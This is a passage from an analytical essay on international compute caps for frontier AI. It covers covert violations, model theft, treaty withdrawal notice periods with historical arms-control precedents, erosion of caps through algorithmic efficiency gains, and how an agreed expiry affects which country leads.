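Methods already leak through distillation. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood argues that distillation lets DeepSeek and other Chinese companies build models close to the frontier without paying for the innovation behind them. He cites a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused these companies of the practice. OpenAI competes with them and has a commercial interest in stronger protection.

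Under Plan A, a covert project could read nearly every new method, since the AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their research. In response, the team would restrict research into better methods and let legal AI improve mainly through more computing power, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. This protects legal developers only while legal training continues and the research restrictions hold.

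Theft could have a more sudden effect. According to a 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, spies could steal models from the top AI data centres of the time, and probably from the most advanced ones then under construction. If B stole A's best model on the first day of the pause, the six-month gap would disappear at once.

But B would then only be level with A, and would have to build a lead through its own research. By an extension of Gan's formula for equally capable rivals, B would need about 37 months, slightly longer than the pause, to make 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, even if it could secretly use all its chips and keep buying more. If B's own research ran at 71% of the leader's speed, as it does for the strongest of Gan's followers with fewer chips than the leader, it would need only about 15 months. So a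 stolen model is most dangerous when the rival that has it was already strong.

### Early suspicion and late proof

"Discovery" can mean anything from an analyst's doubts to a complete record of what the cheater did, and it can come early or late. The compliant states lose no ground if inspectors find diverted chips before anyone trains on them. If inspectors find a project in its second year, those states may learn exactly how much ground they have lost, but they can't get it back. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction about smuggling, where catching a repeat offender often reveals earlier shipments that nobody stopped.

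Gan's model has a single moment of discovery, when a true finding becomes public. In practice, suspicion can come long before proof. Epoch AI notes that the US Commerce Department put a hold on one customer's shipments from the server maker Supermicro long before an indictment made the allegations public. Plan A's range of 0.1% to 1.4% also concerns what China could hide without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. American analysts might have good reason to suspect a project of that size well before they could prove it.

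Suppose B starts cheating at month 12, A's analysts become suspicious three months later, and inspectors obtain firm proof nine months after the cheating began. If A begins its two-month restart on suspicion, its exposure is five months, and it resumes more than three and a half months before B would overtake it. If A waits for proof, its exposure is 11 months, and B has been ahead for more than two months by the time A resumes. But if A acts on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong, it has ended the pause over a violation that never happened.

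The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long it can take to prove a suspected treaty violation. When the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret programme that the treaty banned. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments got detailed inside evidence only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

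Violations of a compute cap should be easier to detect. The convention gave inspectors no routine right to visit laboratories, and a large data centre is much easier to see than a laboratory. But inspectors would have to find B's project within about six and a half months to save A's lead if B begins at month 12. The first public American suspicion of the Soviet programme took nine times as long, and Pasechnik's evidence took more than 25 times as long.

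## The case that an announced withdrawal favours whoever can restart first

A government that announces it is leaving a compute cap tells its rivals who is about to resume and roughly when, which a secret violator would hide. The rivals can start preparing that day, and if they are ready by the time the leaver resumes, they lose no ground.

A country that withdraws from the treaty may have spent a year preparing before it announces the decision. Its head start is the time its rivals still need to restart when it resumes large training runs, so the head start depends heavily on how much notice the treaty requires and whether the country gives it.

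### How a state leaves a treaty

Many arms control treaties let a member leave if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against missiles, also required a departing member to tell the others what the events were, but gave nobody the power to reject the explanation. The notice period is a firmer constraint, and its length varies a lot between treaties.

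| Treaty | Notice a member must give |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days |
| New START (2010) | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 6 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year, and not in the first 3 years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

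In theory, exit clauses make states more willing to join a treaty, since they can leave if others do or if circumstances change. Long notice periods protect the members that stay by making sudden opportunistic exits harder. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) attributes both ideas to earlier studies. Both seem to apply to a compute cap, where the other members could lose their position in the race if one left suddenly.

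The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets default rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision for ending or leaving it, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. A compute cap with no exit clause would therefore be legally harder to leave than most of the treaties in the table. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

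Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't invoke a change that its own breach caused. The rise of an outside country, which Finke gives as one likely trigger, might not qualify, because people who design compute caps already write about this danger and the parties could hardly claim they hadn't foreseen it.

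### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on the outsider case, in which a country that never signed, and used to be far behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. Finke uses build times from Epoch AI, which show that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months and that the fastest planned one of about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, should take 12 months. Four months' notice would free the members by the time even the fastest builder had finished.

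Such a notice period would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

The argument depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes that a training run at the limit needs about as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could reach in a little over a day. An outsider could install that many chips far faster than it could build a gigawatt site, and Finke concedes that build times may fall if the agreement restricts smaller data centres. He also assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's purchases. If they tracked chips well, they would learn of the danger before construction started and could accept a longer notice period.

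The 12 months in the Scher and colleagues draft are instead meant to give the other members time to make sure that the departing state has handed over or permanently disabled its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. After leaving, the state can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on AI hardware. Sanctions would normally come first.

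A state that obeyed these terms would leave without the means to race, and the ranking among the remaining members would not change. But it is hard to see why a state that wanted to race would obey. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and point to North Korea, which accepted sanctions to keep its nuclear programme. An earlier version with the same exit terms, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters describe themselves there as "not well-versed in international law".

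Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, or members could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew. Any of these would change who leads after an exit. For instance, with switches on both sides, a withdrawal might end with each country destroying the other's chips, and the lead would go to whichever could replace its own sooner.

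### What notice is worth to the compliant state

Suppose that B, the follower in the example of countries A and B, announces its withdrawal and is ready to resume as soon as its notice runs out. A begins preparing on the day of the announcement and may resume on the same day as B. Then

A's exposure = A's restart delay − B's notice period

or zero if the notice is longer. Gan does not model notice, so this formula and the results below are inferences that combine his catch-up times with assumed restart delays. The delays are two months for a country whose data centres are standing and staffed, four for one that has to build a site at the fastest speed so far, and 12 for one that needs a new gigawatt site. B makes its announcement at month 12 of the pause.

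| B's notice | Time B needs to catch up once it resumes (months) | A's exposure if restarting takes 2 months | If it takes 4 months | If it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.61 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 months, as in the NPT | about 7.8 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 months, as Finke recommends | about 7.6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 months, as in the ABM Treaty | 7.10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 months, as in the Scher draft | 5.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

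If A can restart within four months, it keeps its lead however much notice B gives. If A needs a year, it loses the lead unless B gives about four and a half months' notice or more. Finke's four-month notice period would be slightly too short, though he chose that figure for a different problem.

The second column shows a drawback of long notice. B keeps adding chips while it waits, so 12 months of waiting shortens its catch-up time by almost three months. This does A no harm if A uses the year to prepare, since it then has no exposure. If A does nothing because it assumes B will change its mind, A's restart delay stays the same and B can catch up faster.

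Notice of withdrawal only helps a state to keep pace if it has a programme it can restart. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush told Russia of the decision on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June, Russia responded in another area of the arms competition by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear warheads. The next day, the Americans broke ground in Alaska on silos for missile interceptors. Russia did not start a matching missile defence programme, despite having received full notice.

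#### When the leaver ignores its notice

If B announces its withdrawal at month 12 and resumes the same day, it gains on A until A restarts. If A takes two months to restart, it is still comfortably ahead when it does. If A takes 12 months, B overtakes it after 8.61 months and has led for more than three months by the time A resumes.

A would not have to wait out the notice period that B had ignored. Under the Vienna Convention, repudiating a treaty without legal grounds is a material breach, and a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it. That party must normally announce its intention and wait three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If A followed the slower procedure, it could prepare while it waited, so if it needed two months to restart, it would be exposed for three months in total.

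North Korea gave one day's notice before leaving the NPT while claiming to respect the treaty's three-month notice rule. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months. By then it had expelled the inspectors. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. That was 45 months after the 2003 announcement, longer than the 36-month pause in the A-and-B example.

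A country that copied this method under a compute cap could suspend its withdrawal notice shortly before it took effect, then revive it later and leave overnight. Drafters could prevent this by adding a sentence that requires a revived notice to run for the full period again.

#### When the leaver prepares in secret

B could legally do much of its preparation before an announcement. Under a cap that limits only training, it could finish data centres, hire engineers and plan its first big run. This would shorten B's restart delay, which is why the formula assumes that B is ready on the first day it is free. If B had not prepared, it might need longer than A to restart, and B would then be the one to lose time by leaving.

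Secret training is more dangerous, because it can continue through a notice period while the other side still obeys the cap. Suppose B secretly resumes development at month 12 and announces at month 15 that it will leave in six months. A is ready by month 17 but keeps to the cap until month 21, as the treaty requires. A's exposure is nine months, and B overtakes it about 12 days before A is free to resume. If B had instead left without notice at month 15, A could have resumed at month 17, four months earlier, with an exposure of only five months.

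These figures assume that B can use all its chips in secret, but inspectors would make that very difficult. If B could secretly use only a hundredth of its chips, it would need about 28 months to catch up even if it could copy freely, so six extra months of cover would matter much less. The danger grows if B uses its announcement as a reason to turn inspectors away. Inspections should therefore continue until the last day of the notice, and the other members should be allowed to leave at once if B obstructs inspections.

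### Who gains from the announcement

Whoever quits first gains mainly by picking the date. It can wait until its new data centres are running, while its rival starts preparing only after the announcement. It can also wait until late in the pause, when its rival has less time to respond. If B had as much computing power as A, it could close a six-month gap in 2.37 months after leaving at month 12, or in 1.22 months after leaving at month 24. If A needed two months to restart and B left without notice, A would barely keep its lead at month 12 and would lose it at month 24. Three months' notice would remove this risk in both cases.

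A leading country that quits can also gain from surprise. Suppose A, the leader, leaves without notice at month 24 and B needs four months to restart. If 12 months' worth of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, B has 3.86 months to respond and restarts a few days too late. Under the more generous assumption in Gan's main example, B has 12 months, which is more than enough time.

These advantages shrink quickly when the quitter gives honest notice. If A and B resume on the same day, B is as far behind as it was when the pause began. In Gan's main calibration, B's own research runs at about 13% of A's full pace, so B cannot pass A unless A slows down. A follower that mainly wanted to take the lead would do better to cheat or to leave without warning. Honest notice makes more sense for a state that already leads, or one that has a reason to leave other than its place in the race.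 The United States already led when it left the ABM Treaty, since it had the money and technology to build missile defences on a scale that Russia could not easily match.

A simultaneous restart favours whoever has the most chips already installed, powered and connected. A developer that served many customers during the cap would have a large fleet of such chips and could move part of it to training within days or weeks. Another developer might have the money for an equally large fleet but still need to build a data centre to house it. With three months' notice, the first developer would start alone, but with 12 months' notice, the second might have a gigawatt site running by the time the cap ended. Longer notice therefore shifts the advantage from developers that already have working data centres to those that can build the most before the cap ends. The developers with working data centres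 probably include most of the companies that led before the cap, if they kept their customers.

This argument assumes that one country's notice releases everyone at the same moment, as it does in a treaty between two countries. When a country leaves a treaty with more members, the Vienna Convention ends the obligations between that country and the others, but those who stay are still bound to one another. The Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem with a clause under which one power's notice ended the treaty for all.

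The Scher draft has no such clause. If B gave 12 months' notice and A took three months to decide to do the same, A would stay bound by the cap for three months after B was free, even with its data centres ready. Members could end the treaty sooner by unanimous consent, but B would still be a member during its notice and could refuse. The draft lets its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, amend the treaty by consensus, so either could block an early change while preparing to leave. The remaining members could still agree in advance to end the treaty among themselves on the day B left. Otherwise, a compliant government that wanted to be free on the same day would have to give its own notice almost immediately, before it knew whether B was serious.

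### When an outsider's rise prompts the withdrawal

Finke's outsider is a third country, C, which never joined the cap. C was always free to train at full speed but lacked the chips. It now has them and starts building a data centre. Suppose C matches the fastest build so far, which took four months. If A gives four months' notice of withdrawal on the day construction begins, the cap stops binding A on the day C's data centre opens. If A's analysts spot the site two months late, C can train for two months before A may respond. The Scher draft requires 12 months' notice, which would give C eight months even if A's analysts spotted the site on the first day of construction.

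C could not use all of that time to pull ahead, because it would have to train its first large model and might start well behind the members' existing ones. The members would also have options besides waiting and leaving. Scher and colleagues propose that they cut off C's supply of chips and, as a last resort, destroy its data centre. If A and B both feared C, they could also raise the limit together without withdrawing, and the notice period would hardly matter. The notice period becomes important when they disagree, for example because B is C's ally or thinks that C threatens only A.

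C's data centre is more likely to start a new race between A and B than to put C in the lead. Finke assumes that countries outside the agreement have much less capacity to develop frontier AI than its members. C would be roughly level with A and B only because the cap stops them from using all their chips in one training run. Without the cap, both could train on a far larger scale, and the first to restart would gain an advantage over the other as well as over C. Finke would include a withdrawal clause only because an outsider like C might exist. He would otherwise leave it out, partly because of the disputes over the American and North Korean exits.

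A state can also use an outsider as a pretext for withdrawing, because it decides for itself whether "extraordinary events" have occurred. When Bush left the ABM Treaty, he said that it hindered the United States from protecting itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". Russia had not broken the treaty, and stricter compliance would not have kept the United States in it. B would be equally unable to keep A in the cap if A cited a building site in C as its reason for leaving.

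## The case that gradual erosion favours developers with the most efficient methods

A compute cap can erode even if every member obeys it, as the models that developers train within the limit improve every year. The developer that gets the most capability out of each FLOP then has the best model, because the cap prevents rivals with worse methods from making up for them by training on more chips.

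Erosion should therefore favour developers with efficient methods, provided methods keep improving while the cap prevents large-scale training. Researchers disagree about whether that progress would continue.

### How a cap loses force without a breach

Better algorithms are the main cause of the cap's erosion. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated these figures and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. A regulator who relied on the outside estimates would have set a threshold too high. Anthropic supported a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold for California's AI safety law, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish warned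 that this could miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A developer loses little by staying just below a threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run at 90% of the limit is only about three weeks of progress behind a run at the full limit.

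Developers can also spend computing power on running models, which a limit on training runs does not count. By one 2025 estimate, the gain from reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series equals the gain from using ten times as much computing power in training, though these models cost more to run. Models can also do research while they run. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

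Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, weakens a training limit in a similar way. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a new model could stay within the limit and still benefit from a much larger training run by learning from one of the larger models that developers are allowed to keep.

Some proposals limit research instead of single runs, so they depend on how that research is defined. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But they concede that capability research is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point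 out that a regulator could count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. That rule would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and public access to models, so they exempt some work and accept a less precise boundary. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

Auditors would then have to check each company's figures. Larsen and Dean think their basic auditing method would fail against companies determined to evade it, but that added measures could limit the error to about 6% even for those companies. They published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail. Their proposal is also for auditing companies, which may be easier than inspections between rival states.

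An error of 6% could still matter a lot. In Gan's model, four times the computing power only doubles the speed of research, so the first few percent add the most speed. Suppose auditors miss 6% of a company's total computing power, and the company would normally spend half of that total on capability research. If the rules banned all capability research, the missed computing power could support it at about 35% of full speed. Neither source makes this calculation.

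Governments may also enforce the same rules differently. One might classify a borderline project as product development and approve it, while another stops a similar project. Companies in the laxer country would then gain an advantage, even though neither government ordered a violation.

Countries outside the treaty face no limit. MIRI worries that members could secretly move research there, and that even a few emigrating researchers could make a difference because so few people can advance the frontier. It thinks that, in the extreme case, an outside country's better algorithms could cancel the members' advantage in chips. But it expects this to take many years, because a country with little computing power would do its research slowly.

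### What a fixed limit permits after two years

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a developer needs a sixth of the FLOP for the same result after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run after two years would therefore achieve what took 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP when the cap began.

The Scher draft's initial cap is close to the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10²⁴. If efficiency improves at the sixfold rate, developers could legally match DeepSeek-R1 after about nine months and gpt-oss-120B after about eleven. The draft restricts research and also lets members change the limit in response to efficiency gains.

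Lowering the limit works only for a while. To keep effective training compute constant, members would have to cut the limit sixfold every year, so it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about 2.6 years. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could reach that limit in about a week, so inspectors would have to find sites far smaller than the hidden data centres they worry about today. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, the limit would fall to 10²² FLOP in just over four years.

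### Whether methods would keep improving under a cap

These calculations assume that algorithms would improve just as fast if training runs stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most had individually less than doubled its efficiency. Together with the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the improvements had raised efficiency by a factor of 7.9, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

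Much of the difference seems to come from the size of training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues estimate this advantage at about 77 times for a training run typical of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 times for one typical of 2023. In their reconstruction, two changes whose benefits grow with computing power account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, part of what looked like a steady flow of inventions came from larger training runs, and a cap would stop that part. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

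The study's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so its figures for large runs depend on long extrapolations. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has since become much more important. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the general finding with a small set of case studies. It identifies some improvements that work at any scale, but the most valuable improvements tend to need a lot of computing power.

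*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Barnett, who also co-wrote the Scher draft, catalogued 36 methods behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. About half could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, although some of these needed many chips for short tests. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP in total, 1/250 of the level at which the Scher draft would require approval for a single run.

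Barnett infers that a cap alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the catalogue covers only successful, published experiments and leaves out later tests at larger scale. The compute needed to develop new methods is also rising. If past trends continue, the median new method in 2028, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and a cap at that level might start to slow research.

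The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett measures how much computing power it takes to try an idea, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much the idea improves efficiency at scale. The transformer took little computing power to invent, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained much larger models. Under a cap, researchers could still invent such methods but would struggle to recognise their value. In 2020, for example, Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data. Later researchers traced its errors partly to the small size of the original experiments. Its replacement, Chinchilla, makes little difference in small training runs but improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 at the amounts of computing power used in 2023.

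Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that current estimates of yearly algorithmic gains are too high for a world with fixed computing power, but probably not by much, because Davidson guesses that companies compare each model with a recent predecessor, which leaves little time for computing budgets to grow. In an example with invented numbers, a threefold yearly gain shrinks to 2.5-fold when computing power stays constant. The same proportional cut would reduce a sixfold gain to fivefold.

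The table shows how much these disagreements matter. Each row assumes that the yearly gain stays constant under the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Effective training at a fixed limit after 2 years | After 4 years | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches a 10²⁶ FLOP run from the start of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 36 times | about 1,300 times | 2.6 |
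| 5-fold | The same rate with Davidson's illustrative cut | 25 times | 625 times | 2.9 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 9 times | 81 times | 4.2 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012–2023 | 4.4 times | 19 times | 6.2 |
| 1.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.7 times | 2.9 times | about 18 |

The last row probably understates the gains from better algorithms, since a 10²⁴ FLOP run is large enough to benefit from methods that help little at 10¹⁶. The sixfold rate is probably too high for a cap that actually constrains developers, unless AI makes research much faster. The remaining range is wide, and no experiment can narrow it much until somebody imposes a cap.

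How much the range matters depends on which capabilities states fear. In a forum exchange, *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest methods. By the table's last column, legal runs under the Scher draft would reach that level in 2.6 years at the fastest rate and in more than six years at the 2.1-fold rate.

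A new kind of algorithm could make all of these projections wrong. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one person fears that researchers will find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thinks that heavily restricting the chip supply would slow algorithmic progress enough to gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### When B makes progress within the rules

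Return to countries A and B, which have both paused frontier development with A six months ahead. B breaks no rule, but it runs existing models for longer, improves its methods in small experiments and learns what it can from A's models. In Gan's constant-speed formula, B would catch up at normal speed in 12 months:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ = ln(4.9) / 0.132 ≈ 12 months

Suppose the cap still halves the speed of both B's own research and its learning from A. Their ratio, u, stays at 3.9, but δ falls by half, so the catch-up time doubles to 24 months. If only B's own research slows down, u doubles to 7.8 and δ does not change, so B catches up in ln(8.8) / 0.132, or about 16 months. Both times would be shorter if B kept adding chips.

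A can use the same opportunities, and it stays ahead as long as it matches B's own research. If B's research runs at half speed, A can match it by working at only about a tenth of A's pre-pause pace. A therefore loses its lead to erosion only if it does almost no research, perhaps because its government interprets the rules more strictly or its companies have moved their researchers to other work.

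A can count on 24 months before B catches up only while the cap continues to slow B. In 12 months at half speed, B makes six months of full-speed progress. If B then abandons the cap, it will catch up in six more months instead of 12. If the cap suddenly collapses at month 16, B will need only four more months, instead of the eight it would need at half speed. If A takes four months to restart, it has to begin by then to be ready before B catches up.

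### Why nothing triggers a response

When a cap erodes gradually, compliant states have plenty of warning, but no discovery of a violation or notice of withdrawal forces them to decide at any particular time. Their evidence is a series of legal models, each slightly better than the last, and a government that accepted one has no obvious reason to object to the next.

The change also becomes harder to see. When B works at half speed, it closes about 1.4 months of A's six-month lead in the first three months, but only about 0.3 months in the last three months before it draws level. Epoch AI's measurements of the American lead vary by several months, so a change of 0.3 months would be too small to detect.

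States could fix when a review happens by agreeing in advance on a measurement that triggers it. One candidate, which Kaplan discusses, is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. But loss does not measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, including much of its ability to write code and solve scientific problems. A trigger based on loss alone could therefore fail to start a review even if models allowed under the cap became much more capable.

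### Warships designed to fit a treaty

The naval treaties between the world wars show how designers adapt to a limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not restrict their number, and the major navies soon built many ships up to both limits. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan had already used up its allowance, so in 1931 it began building the *Mogami*, which carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and counted as a light cruiser.

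The designers of the *Mogami* also planned for the end of the treaty, building the ship so that the navy could later replace its guns with 8-inch ones. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and by 1940 the *Mogami* and its sister ships had the larger guns. The United States responded to the *Mogami* with the *Brooklyn* class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns. It began building the first in 1935, more than three years after Japan had started, partly because money was short.

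Some of the *Mogami*'s apparent efficiency was false. Japan declared the ship at 8,500 tons, but it was considerably heavier. Its light, welded hull also proved too weak, and the navy had to strengthen it. Similarly, if a company that claimed to be within a compute cap released a surprisingly good model, inspectors would be unsure whether it had found a better algorithm or hidden part of the training. Rapid but legal progress therefore makes cheating harder to recognise.

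### Secret methods and published methods

If developers keep their methods secret, the one with the most efficient methods benefits most from erosion. At the sixfold rate, a six-month lead in algorithms is equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much computing power. Without a cap, a rival could close that gap by using that much more computing power for training, but under a cap it has to find or copy the better methods.

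The developer with the best methods may not be today's leader. Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, 凤凰网 reports, but it can't check because they don't disclose their figures. If it is right, a strict limit on training would help it against companies whose main strength is the number of chips they own. Scarcity may also change which developers have the best methods. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and look for methods that work with little compute. Chinese companies already have practice at this because of American export controls. A low limit could therefore narrow the American lead before anyone left the treaty.

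Secrecy slows a follower down. In the example where the cap halves B's own research, B needs 24 months instead of 16 if better security also halves what it learns from A.

But developers can also accumulate secret methods without using them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet applied in a large run. A developer that holds such a stock when the cap ends can apply it all at once. Rivals who judged that developer by the models it trained within the cap would have underestimated it. Lifland adds that China could steal the unused methods, or they could spread more generally. A thief with many chips might then gain more from the methods than their inventor.

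If developers publish their methods, as Plan A would require, the cap may erode faster, because everyone can build on everyone else's results. But then no developer keeps an efficiency advantage for long. The gains go to followers inside the treaty, countries outside it and covert projects.

Publishing methods makes chips more important once the cap is gone. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small ones. A published method that saves little compute at 10²⁴ FLOP might save a lot at 10²⁷. All developers would have read about the method, but only those with enough chips could find out which methods work at that scale.

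## The case that an agreed expiry preserves or levels the old ranking

If a compute cap ends on terms that every member accepted, all developers may resume scaling on the same day, without anyone first having to discover a violation. One view is that they will then rank in the same order as when the cap began, because it held all of them back. Another is that negotiators can change the order by using the years under the cap to let weaker developers catch up.

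A freeze usually keeps the leader in front, but the lead may shrink or grow, depending largely on the follower's chips. Levelling could also work, but a leader that expects to win safely has little reason to accept it.

### A date or a condition

According to Finke, a fixed expiry date with a vote on extension is easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but the date may have little to do with whether AI has become safer to develop. A condition based on preparedness, meaning progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI, would track the danger better but be harder to verify. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty.

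Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. The members would have to accept these conditions, which would need to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

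An end date gives every member the same warning from the start, while a condition for ending the cap can favour particular developers. One of Finke's example conditions would require a model above a set capability level that produces no harmful output when motivated testers try to break it. The first company to build one would have a safety method that its rivals lacked, and possibly a head start. Another would require a single global AI project. If the project had to include a particular state, that state could prolong the cap by refusing to join, perhaps until its own developers had caught up.

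The main weakness of an expiry date is that developers who feel sure the members won't renew the cap can spend its last months building data centres, collecting data and designing their first large training runs. Finke notes that members might have to restrict this preparation too, which would make the cap harder to enforce. An inspector can count the FLOP in a training run, but can't easily tell whether a half-built data centre is for customers or for a huge run on the first day after expiry.

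A known expiry date also lets companies time their lobbying. A company that had spent billions preparing for expiry would lose money if the members renewed the cap, so it would have a reason to lobby against renewal. Preparation could therefore make expiry more likely.

### Restarting on the same day

Countries A and B have both halted frontier development for 36 months, with A six months ahead. If they resume on the same day, B gets no head start. The order then depends on which country has chips installed and powered, has kept its research staff and has planned its first training runs.

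Suppose B is ready on the day of the expiry, but A's companies have let researchers go and need two months to rebuild their teams. If Gan's main calibration is extended to month 36, B would need about 3.5 months to catch up, so A would stay ahead. A stronger B, with half of A's computing power and no need to copy, would catch up in 27 days, before A had rebuilt its teams.

Even if both countries are equally ready, A's lead differs from its lead at signing. The chips they add during a three-year pause let both countries do research eight times as fast. The table shows the effect on A's lead over the stronger B. These results follow from Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing, but he does not report them.

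| When both countries restart | Months A then needs to reach the top of Gan's scale | Months B needs | A's lead at the top (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
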